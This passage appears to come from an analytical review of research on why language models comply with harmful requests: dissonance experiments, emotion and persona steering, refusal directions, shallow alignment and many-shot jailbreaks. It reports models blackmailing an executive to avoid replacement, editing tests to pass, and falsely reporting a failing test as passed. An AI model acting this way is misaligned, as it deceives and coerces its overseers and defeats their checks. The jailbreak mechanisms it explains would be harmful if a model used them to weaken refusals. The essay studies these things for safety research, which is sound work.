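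The gap between favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 when the model was told which to write and 2.32 when it had a choice. About three quarters of the larger gap was therefore present without choice. Choice added the remaining 0.56, which is far too large to be chance in a sample of this size. Relative to the essays on statistics, choice strengthened the shift about equally in both directions, by 0.29 for favourable essays and 0.27 for hostile ones.

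Lehr and colleagues also report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Comparing favourable with hostile essays, d was 3.23 when the model was told which essay to write and 4.18 when it was given a choice. They call these effects enormous compared with those in people. But one model answering the same question repeatedly varies much less than a group of people does, which makes d larger for the same difference in averages. In one of their pilot studies, average ratings of 4.93 and 2.03 gave a d of 18.8 because nearly every answer within each group was the same. The shifts in scale points are easier to interpret. According to Harvard, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a favourable essay than after choosing a hostile one, and rated his effect on Russia two points higher.

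Lehr and colleagues checked whether the model had written better essays when it had a choice. They had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for clarity, positivity and two other qualities. Controlling for these ratings reduced the effect of choice only from 0.56 to 0.53. Essay quality is therefore an unlikely explanation, though four ratings cannot capture everything in a 600-word text. A stricter test would place each essay after both kinds of instruction.

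The wording of the instructions is a bigger problem. Both prompts mentioned both sides, but the one that offered a choice gave a reason for wanting one of them, while the order forcefully told the model to take one and gave no reason. The prompts therefore differed in politeness and justification as well as in choice. In a pilot study, the researchers also removed the choice more mildly, by telling the model that they had assigned it a side at random. Choice widened the gap by 0.91 compared with an order, but by only 0.52 compared with random assignment. With about 20 conversations in each condition, this difference could be chance, but we would also expect it if being ordered about had an effect of its own.

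Lehr and colleagues report twelve pilot studies, which is unusually open. The effect of choice appeared in the first two pilots but was unclear in the next two, after what they suspected was an unannounced update to the model. The effect became more consistent when they asked the model to confirm that it had chosen freely. They later dropped that question and told the model to disregard the essay instead. They registered their plan for the second study before collecting its data, so they did not pick a lucky result from many attempts. But the registered study used one wording for each condition, and repeating a prompt 150 times cannot show whether another wording would give the same result.

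The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, reasoning that choice can matter only to something that treats itself as the one choosing. They do not claim that the model is conscious or feels discomfort, and they describe its behaviour as mimicry. The title of their January 2025 preprint used the term "cognitive consistency". The title of the version published in the journal PNAS used "cognitive dissonance" instead, which refers to a stronger theory.

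### The objection and the reply

Cummins and colleagues responded with *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They note that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unexpected ways, and that explaining such changes doesn't require an analogue of a self. In their own experiment, the slant of an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote it. They conclude that the model was responding to the content of its prompt, and that there was no conflict between having written an essay and holding a different view.

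The experiment on authorship bears most directly on the effect of the essays. If someone else's essay moves the model's ratings, they can shift without the model having argued against its own opinion. Lehr and colleagues partly agree, having themselves pointed out that favourable text in the context may make later favourable text more probable, and that people ordered to write an essay do not usually shift as much as the model did. However, the objection would be stronger if the model's own essays had no more influence than identical essays by other people. Showing that both have some influence does not rule out an extra effect of authorship.

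The effect of choice has to be explained by the premise about irrelevant details, which is much less specific. Small changes in wording can have large effects, but this does not predict that offering a choice will raise ratings after a favourable essay and lower them after a hostile one. The same premise could be used against almost any experiment on a language model. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff make a related complaint about people who call models "just" next-token predictors without specifying what capacity they lack.

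In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny that they treated the model as human, because they had written only that it mimics dissonance. They also present new data that they think invalidate the critics' evidence. To support the claim about a self, such data would have to show that an essay influences the model more when the model wrote it, and that the extra influence of choice disappears when somebody else made the choice. Showing only that choice matters would not be enough, because Cummins and colleagues can attribute that effect to wording.

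The content of the context is enough to explain most of the change in ratings, and this explanation is not specific to dissonance. The two sides disagree mainly about the remaining quarter of the gap.

### Thirty-nine laboratories and no effect of choice

Lehr and colleagues treated it as established that choice increases attitude change in people. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, in which students wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus. That experiment had ten people in each condition and found an effect of d = 2.40, much larger than the averages of about 0.5 and 0.8 in meta-analyses of induced-compliance experiments.

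In most of the laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees, which hardly any of them wanted. The experimenter told one group to begin, but reminded another that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing and had them sign a form. A third group, also given a choice, suggested other topics for a university committee to look into. Students then rated their support for higher fees from 1 to 9. Most had also rated it at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much each person's support had changed.

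| Group | Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | Support for higher fees afterwards | Change since the earlier rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| For higher fees, with a choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| For higher fees, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Other topics, with a choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students who had a choice did feel freer, but they were no more in favour of higher fees than those who had been told to write. The difference was d = −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, which excludes anything close to the published averages. Arguing for higher fees did raise support, by 0.46 points compared with writing about other topics (d = 0.26).

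The students who argued for higher fees also felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted, whether or not they had a choice. This supports one part of Festinger's theory and is hard to explain by self-perception alone. But among students who had a choice, those who reported more discomfort were less favourable to higher fees, the opposite of what one might expect if people change their minds to relieve discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they asked about feelings only after the students had given their opinions, when any change of mind could already have reduced the discomfort. Students may also have persuaded themselves with their own arguments and disliked the task for unrelated reasons.

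Critics replied that the students who had been told to write still felt too free, since their average rating of 4.44 is near the middle of the scale. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that nine earlier studies reported even more perceived freedom in this condition and still counted as support for the theory. Another team reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer while arguing for higher fees had changed their minds more. This correlation may not be causal, because students who strongly opposed higher fees may have felt less free and also been less willing to change their minds.

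Sleegers and colleagues also list about a hundred earlier induced-compliance studies. None was preregistered, and most had fewer than 20 people per condition. With 15 people in each of two groups, a true effect of half a standard deviation would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. A literature of such studies that nearly always reports success is a poor guide to how people behave, though a language model trained on it may learn the expected behavior very well.

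### Why would a model show what people did not?

Writing the essay had a similar effect on GPT-4o and the students, but having a choice did not. One explanation is that the model learned the result from psychology texts. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, the replication's lead researchers say that most psychology textbooks cover the theory and how researchers study it. Lehr and colleagues took their instructions from human experiments, so the model may have recognised the set-up. Similarly, gpt-oss-120B gave in to the majority in Bose's conformity experiment only when the prompt named the experiment. Recall could explain the effect of choice, but not why GPT-4o's ratings also changed a great deal when it was ordered to write. A model reciting the textbook result should have changed them very little.

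The model could also have learned the pattern from ordinary language, without any text about dissonance. Suppose that half of all writers admire a politician. When free to choose, 80% of the admirers and 30% of the others write a favourable essay. The chance that the writer of such an essay is an admirer is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

If everyone obeys an order to write a favourable essay, the essay is no evidence of the writer's opinion, and the chance stays at 0.50. A model that predicts what the writer of a text would say next should therefore give a higher rating after a free choice. Bem thought people make this inference about themselves, but a model could make it about any writer, and it doesn't require discomfort. Lehr told Harvard that dissonance "isn't known to be embedded in language" as group biases are, but it would not have to be if readers in general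 treat a free choice as better evidence of an opinion. I think this inference, together with ordinary carry-over from the essay's content, is the simplest explanation of the effect of choice, but nobody has tested it against the others.

Sensitivity to wording remains a serious possibility, because "I insist" may affect a model in ways unrelated to choice. The phrase also makes the comparison with people less exact, since the students who had no choice were told in a neutral tone to start, while GPT-4o received a blunt order. If only a blunt order removes the sense of choice, the replication may have missed a real human effect. The nine earlier studies are evidence against this, though they were small.

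An experiment could separate these accounts by using essays that agree with the model's existing view. Choice should then make little difference if dissonance is the cause, because dissonance needs a conflict, but it should still matter if the model infers opinions from choices. The Putin study was poorly suited to this test because the model had no single prior attitude for an essay to contradict. In pilot conversations about statistics, GPT-4o rated Putin's effect on Russia at about 3, his leadership at about 4 (the midpoint) and his vision at almost 6. A favourable essay conflicted with the first rating and agreed with the last.

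Researchers could also show the model a conversation in which another writer either chose a side or was told which side to take, and ask how that writer would rate Putin. If the predicted ratings show the same effect of choice, the effect doesn't depend on the model's sense of itself. To test for recall of published findings, researchers could disguise the experiment, or invent a psychological finding and check whether models trained on descriptions of it begin to show it.

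Recall is easiest to detect when people don't behave as a published effect predicts, as seems to be the case here, because a model trained on the literature may still reproduce the effect. Professor priming would be another useful case, since a model that did better on a quiz after writing about a professor would match the published result rather than how people behave.

### Newer models

Lehr and colleagues collected their main results through the ChatGPT website in October and November 2024. Even then, the effect seemed to change with updates, and GPT-4o's ratings varied between accounts on the same day. When they tried OpenAI's programming interface, the model refused so many questions after the essays on statistics that they could not use those conditions. Because the result depends so much on version and setting, researchers need to repeat it with the models of 2026 before assuming that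 it applies to them.

More recent studies address related questions without varying choice. In June 2026, Lerman reported a study of how four models responded to conflicting evidence on 12 health claims when source authority and evidence quality varied. The models differed substantially in how easily they changed their positions, but none moved much towards clearly false claims. A general drive to resolve conflicts would not by itself explain this, since the models' prior knowledge evidently mattered.

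The forum post *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* describes giving models self-contradictory identities in their system prompts and offering to switch them to coherent ones. Models could stably prefer to keep the contradictory identity. This preference was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the post suggests that earlier models often failed to notice the contradiction. If inconsistency pushed models to resolve it, they should have accepted the switch, at least when they noticed the contradiction.

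### What this means for jailbreaks

The GPT-4o study is the best evidence that a language model behaves as dissonance theory predicts, but it doesn't show whether dissonance affects refusals. It measured the model's opinion of a politician, and when the model refused to write an essay, the researchers discarded the conversation and started again. Testing whether dissonance explains jailbreaks would require the same experiment as testing consistency pressure, in which a model grants a first request either freely or under orders.

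Even if the free choice had the larger effect on later requests, that would be weaker evidence for dissonance than it appears. When an assistant helps although it could have declined, its help is better evidence of how it treats such requests than when it is ordered to help. A model that just continues the conversation in the most likely way could therefore comply more often after a free choice. Also, 39 laboratories could not find the effect of choice in people, so that effect is a doubtful sign of dissonance.

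The theory is also compatible with several outcomes, because people can reduce dissonance by changing an attitude, deciding that the matter is trivial or denying responsibility. Sleegers and colleagues warn that this could make the theory impossible to refute. The risk is at least as great when the theory is applied to jailbreaks, since Wang and colleagues do not specify what a model should be consistent with.

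The distinctive feature of dissonance would be a state that comes between the conflict and its resolution. Researchers would need to find something inside the model that rises when its reply conflicts with its safety training and falls once the conflict is resolved. Suppressing it without changing the text should make the model less likely to comply. Until someone finds such a state, developers have more reason to work on the effect of the earlier text. For example, they could run a separate check on each request without the preceding conversation. That check would miss requests that are harmful only in context, so it could supplement but not replace a review of the whole conversation.

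## Emotion and personality as internal causes

Nobody has found a state in a language model that does what dissonance is supposed to do in people, but some researchers attribute safety failures to other states, such as anxiety, an agreeable personality, or a persona (a character the model has begun to play). To support such a claim, researchers can give the model questionnaires or emotional texts and observe its answers. They can also find a pattern in its activations that accompanies the emotion or trait, change it, and count how often the model misbehaves.

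### Stressful stories before a harmful request

Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *FreakOut-LLM*, tested whether an emotional context makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They put a short text in the system prompt and then made one of 520 requests from a public benchmark. Five of the texts were stressful first-person stories about an ambush, a desert patrol, a hurricane, a home invasion and a road collision. Six were relaxing, such as a walk in autumn, and two were neutral explanations of a legislature and a vacuum cleaner. A separate model judged each reply without seeing the text in the system prompt. Over ten models, the results were:

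| Text in the system prompt | Replies | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 1.81% |
| Neutral | 10,400 | 1.58% |
| Relaxing | 31,200 | 1.61% |
| Stressful | 26,000 | 2.61% |

Stressful stories multiplied the odds of compliance by 1.67 compared with neutral texts, or about one more harmful answer for every 97 requests. The increase was statistically reliable in five of the ten models. It was largest in Qwen3-8B, where compliance rose from 1.25% to 3.77%, and absent in Phi-4.

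In the five open-weight models, each of the five short stressful stories led to more compliance (3.2% to 4.2%) than any of the eight other short texts (2.0% to 2.7%), so the effect did not depend on a single story. The story form is unlikely to explain the difference, because the relaxing texts were also immersive first-person stories. But every stressful story also described physical danger, and a harmful request may seem less out of place after a text about an ambush. To separate the effects of danger and distress, researchers would need to test a calm military report of the same ambush and a distressing story without danger, such as one about a bereavement.

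Kuznetsov and colleagues also scored the open-weight models on five questionnaires about anxiety, depression, stress and resilience, using the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers. Across 22 versions of the texts, the absolute correlation between scores and compliance was at least 0.70 for every questionnaire. They concluded that the measured psychological state predicts whether an attack succeeds.

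Their figures for individual texts do not support this. The correlation between depression scores and compliance is about −0.12 among the ten stressful versions and about −0.26 among the other twelve. Stressful texts raise both depression scores and compliance, which produces the overall correlation. The long version of the story labelled "military" produced the highest depression score but the lowest compliance of any stressful text. The questionnaire can therefore identify which kind of text a model has read, but it does not help predict compliance once that is known. A model that has just read a frightened narrator's account should also give a higher probability to anxious answers simply because they continue the text.

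### Personality tests

Personality questionnaires have more basic problems. According to Lin's review, *From Prompts to Constructs*, Sühr and colleagues found in 2025 that models may agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. If a model rates both statements 5 out of 5, the usual scoring reverses the introvert rating to 1 and averages the two. The model then scores 3 and looks moderately extroverted, even though it agreed fully with two contradictory statements.

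Lin describes several other ways such scores can mislead. The questions from standard personality tests appear on the web, so a model may reproduce familiar answers. Training that rewards pleasant replies can also lead a model to endorse nearly every desirable statement, so that traits that are separate in people merge into one. A high score for agreeableness may reflect this training and be a poor guide to whether the model would help with fraud.

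The scores also predict behaviour poorly. In conversations about practical tasks, models' personality scores mostly correlated weakly with the personality users perceived. The scores agreed better with profiles researchers had assigned to the models and, to varying degrees, with readers' impressions of stories the models wrote. A questionnaire may therefore measure how well a model plays a character it has been given. To show that agreeableness causes jailbreaks, researchers would need scores that predict compliance with harmful requests better than a general tendency to say yes does.

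Even some studies of models' activations rely on these questionnaires. *PERSONA* (2026) added patterns for traits such as "outgoing" to a model's activations and then gave it a 44-question personality test. For nearly every trait, the score changed in proportion to the amount added. But a pattern taken from outgoing language should make outgoing answers more probable, so the test shows that researchers can control how the model describes itself, but not that they can control what it does.

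### Extracting a direction

A more direct method uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations, that is, a list of numbers that researchers can add or subtract. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure:

1. Write one instruction that brings out a trait, such as "evil", and one that suppresses it.
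2. Have the model answer 20 questions under five wordings of each instruction.
3. Have another model score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and keep only answers that pass on both.
4. Average the activations over the words of the remaining answers, separately for the two instructions.
5. Subtract one average from the other. The difference, v, is the persona vector.

To test the vector, researchers add it to the activations while the model answers new questions that do not mention the trait:

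new activation = old activation + c × typical size × v / |v|

Dividing v by its length, |v|, keeps only its direction, and c sets the strength. Suppose activations consisted of just two numbers, averaging (2.0, 0.5) for evil answers and (0.5, 0.5) for harmless ones. Then v would be (1.5, 0), and its direction (1, 0). If activations typically had a length of 4, a strength of 0.25 would add 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the first number and leave the second unchanged. Researchers call this kind of addition steering.

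Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits, including "evil", at many points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, before there was an assistant whose personality they could describe, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. Random directions, and vectors computed after shuffling the labels, had almost no effect. The researchers had obtained the trait vectors using descriptions of a fictional character called Alex. "Evil" is thus the name of a kind of character that the model learned to write about, and preference alignment later made the model less likely to write that way.

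A direction that clearly distinguishes two sets of text does not necessarily steer a model well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found practically no relation between the distance separating the two averages and how well the vector worked. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried to identify emotions without a language model, by averaging fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur together. These averages assigned stories to the correct one of twelve emotions 41 to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. The stories never named the emotion, but a story about grief still contains words associated with grief. Being able to read "fear" from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond such associations, and stronger evidence has to come from experiments that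 change the activations.

### Naming a feature after testing it

Persona vectors start from a named trait, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found influential features first and named them afterwards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they studied why GPT-4o gave malicious answers to all sorts of questions after further training on narrow bad examples, such as wrong advice about car maintenance. They used a second network to break the model's activations into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most with the training, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on malicious answers. They then read the texts that activated these ten features and called the most influential one a "toxic persona".

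Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the retrained versions. The researchers chose features for their effect before naming them, so the name could not bias the choice. The name is still an interpretation of a sample of texts, and another reader might have called the same feature "sarcastic villain". In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open-weight models and raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They traced these features to web documents about villains and domination, which again suggests that the models learned them from characters in text.

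### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

The best-known evidence for emotion as an internal cause comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without using the emotion's name. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that were common in neutral dialogues.

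They then steered an early version of the model in a fictional office, where an AI assistant learns that it will be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. (The final version recognised the test too often to be useful.) They also gave the model programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. The table shows the results for the office and for one of the programming tasks, with a steering strength of 0.05:

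| Change to the activations | Blackmail | Cheating on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% of the time when they added it. Adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects, which would be surprising if steering merely disrupted the model.

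Other emotions had different effects. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a negative mood is not enough to cause it. Subtracting "nervous" increased it, and the model then expressed fewer moral doubts. Adding a little anger raised the blackmail rate. Adding a lot lowered it, but this did not mean the model behaved better, because it exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat.

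Adding the "desperate" vector often increased cheating without leaving any sign of emotion in the model's text. Someone reading that text or giving the model a questionnaire could easily miss such a cause. But Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. The vectors mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the model used the same ones for the assistant, the user and characters in stories. The model may therefore cheat because it represents a desperate character and continues the text as such a character would.

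*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the findings as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* concludes that the vectors change what Claude writes but do not reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. These objections concern whether the state counts as an emotion and do not dispute the effect on blackmail.

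### Desperation or a task that is going badly?

A model that keeps failing a test might cheat because it represents despair, or because it represents that its approach isn't working. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared these possibilities in *Breaking Bad*. They had three open-weight models write stories in which 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, were going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating and no emotional words. They took the difference in average activations between the two sets of stories as a direction, which they called "task badness".

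They tested Qwen3.6-27B on a programming task with contradictory tests, where it nearly always cheated by editing the tests. They then subtracted various directions, each at a strength of 0.25:

| Direction subtracted | Cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | No change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| The task is impossible | 80% |
| The task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| The task is going badly | 39% |

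Desperation had a real effect. Subtracting it reduced cheating by 33 points, but subtracting nostalgia, which has no obvious connection with cheating, also reduced it by 14 points, so perhaps 14 of the 33 points are unrelated to desperation. Task badness had a much larger effect than either.

Emotion is still relevant. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the task-badness direction into a part that a mixture of 53 emotion directions could reproduce and a remainder. Subtracting the emotional part cut cheating to 33%, compared with 70% when they subtracted the remainder at the same strength. The emotional part resembled a blend of desperation, shame, frustration and being overwhelmed. The researchers conclude that the direction represents a general interpretation of how the work is going rather than a single emotion.

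Even without steering, the direction became more active before Qwen cheated. It grew from 3.8% to 6.1% of the typical activation size over the ten preceding turns, then fell back afterwards. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. In a random pair of one cheating run and one honest run, the cheating run shows the larger rise 77% of the time. However, the steering was about ten times as strong as this natural rise, so the natural state probably explains only part of the cheating.

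Results were less consistent in other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness at a strength of 0.10 reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it at 0.05 did not increase cheating, and task badness was as high in honest failures as in dishonest ones. In Gemma-4-31B, steering could both increase and reduce cheating on one task. On a second task, neither task badness nor desperation had any effect, possibly because the instructions did not make clear that copying a competitor's work was forbidden.

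Doubling the strength in Qwen eliminated cheating, but in 13 of 20 attempts the model repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. Cheating served no purpose once the model no longer registered the failure. Scores on standard ability tests fell by a few points at most, so they would hardly have revealed the problem.

### What would justify the name

The word "desperation" does add something to "direction 17". It suggested in advance that the direction would increase both blackmail and cheating and that calm would reduce them, and both predictions were right. The name is justified to the extent that it continues to make better predictions than its rivals. For desperation, the main controls and the results so far are:

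| Control | Result that would support the name | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of the same size | They do not change misbehaviour | Supported in Qwen |
| Other emotions | Their effects are weaker or different | Supported for sadness in Claude, but in Qwen a blend of emotions had a stronger effect |
| Directions for the state of the task | Their effects are weaker | True of "impossible" in Qwen, but not of "going badly" |
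| Other tasks | Misbehaviour rises wherever a desperate person might break a rule | Supported for blackmail and cheating in Claude, but not on Gemma's second task |
| New prompts without steering | The direction is more active before misbehaviour | Supported in Claude, but with only six versions of the office story |

If a vector is correctly labeled "fear", adding it should sometimes make a model more cautious, because a frightened person may avoid a risky act that a desperate one would attempt. Blackmail rose when researchers subtracted the "nervous" vector, which fits this prediction, but one scenario is not enough to show that the label is right.

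Researchers could test whether the emotion names help predict behaviour by asking people to predict, from the names alone, how each of the 171 emotions will change a new kind of misbehaviour. They could compare these predictions with predictions based only on each emotion's pleasantness and intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these two qualities account for much of the arrangement of the vectors. If the predictions based on names are no better, "unpleasant and intense" would be a more accurate label than "desperate".

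Finding a direction that steers a model's output is not enough by itself to show that an emotion is an internal cause. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found emotion directions that changed the output of a model with only 124 million parameters. Researchers also have to check that the model still writes sensibly when steered. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity.

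Another rival explanation for jailbreaks is that steering vectors act directly on refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that these vectors often overlap with the direction that represents refusal, and that this overlap helps explain why they change compliance with harmful requests. A vector named "anxiety" might weaken refusals because part of it points the opposite way from the refusal direction. Researchers can subtract that part and test whether the rest still weakens refusals.

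The Claude and Qwen experiments measured blackmail and cheating, while Kuznetsov and colleagues measured harmful answers without examining the models' internals. Nobody has yet combined the two approaches. One could measure activation along the fear and desperation directions while an open-weight model reads the stressful stories, then hold each at its level for the relaxing stories and repeat the harmful requests. If fear causes the extra compliance, holding fear down should remove it, but holding down nostalgia or a random direction should not. With rates as low as 1.6% and 2.6%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require at least 3,000 replies per condition.

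## Explanations from training and internal computation

Computer scientists have also explained jailbreaks without using psychological terms. They point to the text a model learned from, the way it represents a request, and the part of a reply that safety training changes. Most of these explanations date from 2023 and 2024, and later work has confirmed some parts and revised others.

### Two ways safety training can fall short

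*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposes two causes of safety failures. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered.

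If competing objectives explain the failures, compliance should rise when refusing would also mean disobeying an otherwise harmless instruction. If mismatched generalization explains them, compliance should rise as requests become less like the safety training data, until the model no longer understands them. Small models may reach that limit early. For example, one small model in the benchmark study by Nguyen and colleagues merely translated requests back into English.

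*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a "prominent hypothesis". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested the second by combining kinds of input that a model could resist separately, and reported supporting results. But combining inputs also places more demands on the model at once, so competing objectives could explain the same results.

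The competing-objectives explanation resembles the dissonance theory of Wang and colleagues, which also begins with a conflict between helpfulness and safety. Their theory adds a state that the model is driven to resolve. In the competing-objectives explanation, two learned tendencies shift the logits in opposite directions, and the stronger one determines the response. Like dissonance, this explanation is easy to apply after the fact, because researchers can claim that almost any successful jailbreak appealed to helpfulness. To avoid this, they could first measure how reliably a model follows a jailbreak's instruction when it accompanies a harmless request, and use that to predict how much the instruction will weaken refusals.

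### Refusal and judged harm

The clearest evidence about models' internal computation concerns the refusal direction, whose removal makes models answer harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

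This account predicts that a successful jailbreak will reduce activity along the refusal direction. However, with that direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 test requests without its default system prompt, but to only 22.6% with it. The prompt must therefore have acted through something other than that direction. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

According to *Minionese* (2026), later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) showed that whole families of directions can control refusal, rather than just one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, impossible and incomplete requests. The directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet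 adding any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated refusal from the model's judgement of harm. Adding their harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing that judgement. They also found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

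Distinguishing the harm representation from the refusal representation helps separate psychological accounts that predict the same reply. If earlier text anchors a model's estimate of harm, the harm representation should change. If pressure makes the model comply even though it still represents the request as harmful, only the refusal representation should change.

The evidence so far suggests that different jailbreaks work in different ways. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that the harm representation was weaker in successful jailbreaks for most models, though much less so in one of them. The paper validated its harm direction by showing that adding it caused refusals, but adding a refusal direction would do the same. *HARC* (2026) measured both harm and refusal directions and found that one attack weakened refusal but not the model's judgment of harm, another weakened the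 judgment of harm while activating refusal, and a third weakened both. A single psychological cause is unlikely to explain all three patterns.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, traced where the influence of judged harm is lost when a request appears inside a role-play. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then subtracted the average activations for the harmless requests from those for the harmful ones. Call this difference r for plain requests and d for requests inside the role-play. The share of the original difference that survives is

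share retained = (d · r) / (r · r)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If r is (2, 0) and d is (0.5, 1), the share is 1/4, or 25%. In successful jailbreaks, the difference remained strong while the model read the request but weakened at the point where its reply began. Adding back what was missing at that point restored refusals. Since a strong enough push can make a model refuse even a question about yoga, the researchers also tested their changes on the harmless requests.

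They also added and removed parts of the role-play separately. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with others. This is another reason not to rank principles of persuasion by testing each with only one pair of prompts.

### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. At each position in a set of harmful answers, they compared a chat model's probabilities for the next token with those of the base model it came from. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

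D = Σ p_i × log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the chat model's probability for token i and q_i is the base model's. Take a vocabulary of two words. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9, D is about 1.76. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 in one model and 0.5 each in the other, D is only 0.02. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

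If this account is right, the opening words should largely determine the rest of the reply, even in a model with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. When replies already contained the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

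The base models had no safety training, and the researchers wrote the opening of the reply. The models continued with a refusal because that is what usually follows those words in written text. From outside, this resembles consistency pressure within a single reply, but the models had made no earlier decision to refuse.

Qi and colleagues also explain why training would produce this weakness. People rarely write training examples in which an assistant starts a harmful answer and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training hardly ever penalises it for continuing one. The researchers therefore trained models on replies that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, which often made the models more resistant to several kinds of attack.

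*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its method has the model write an assessment before deciding whether to answer, and most of the change from training then occurs around that decision instead of in the first words.

However, models do represent harm later in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn at various points in harmful replies. The later the tokens appeared, the more clearly their activations showed that the reply was harmful. *HARC* found that the harm and refusal signals returned during the reply for two of its three attacks, but too late to change the reply's course. A model can therefore continue an answer that it represents as harmful.

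### Many examples in the context

In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured what happens when the context contains up to hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly. With five examples, Claude 2.0 did not follow the pattern on their tests, but with 256 it did so consistently. The probability P of the unwanted reply followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

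average of −log P = C × n^(−α) + K

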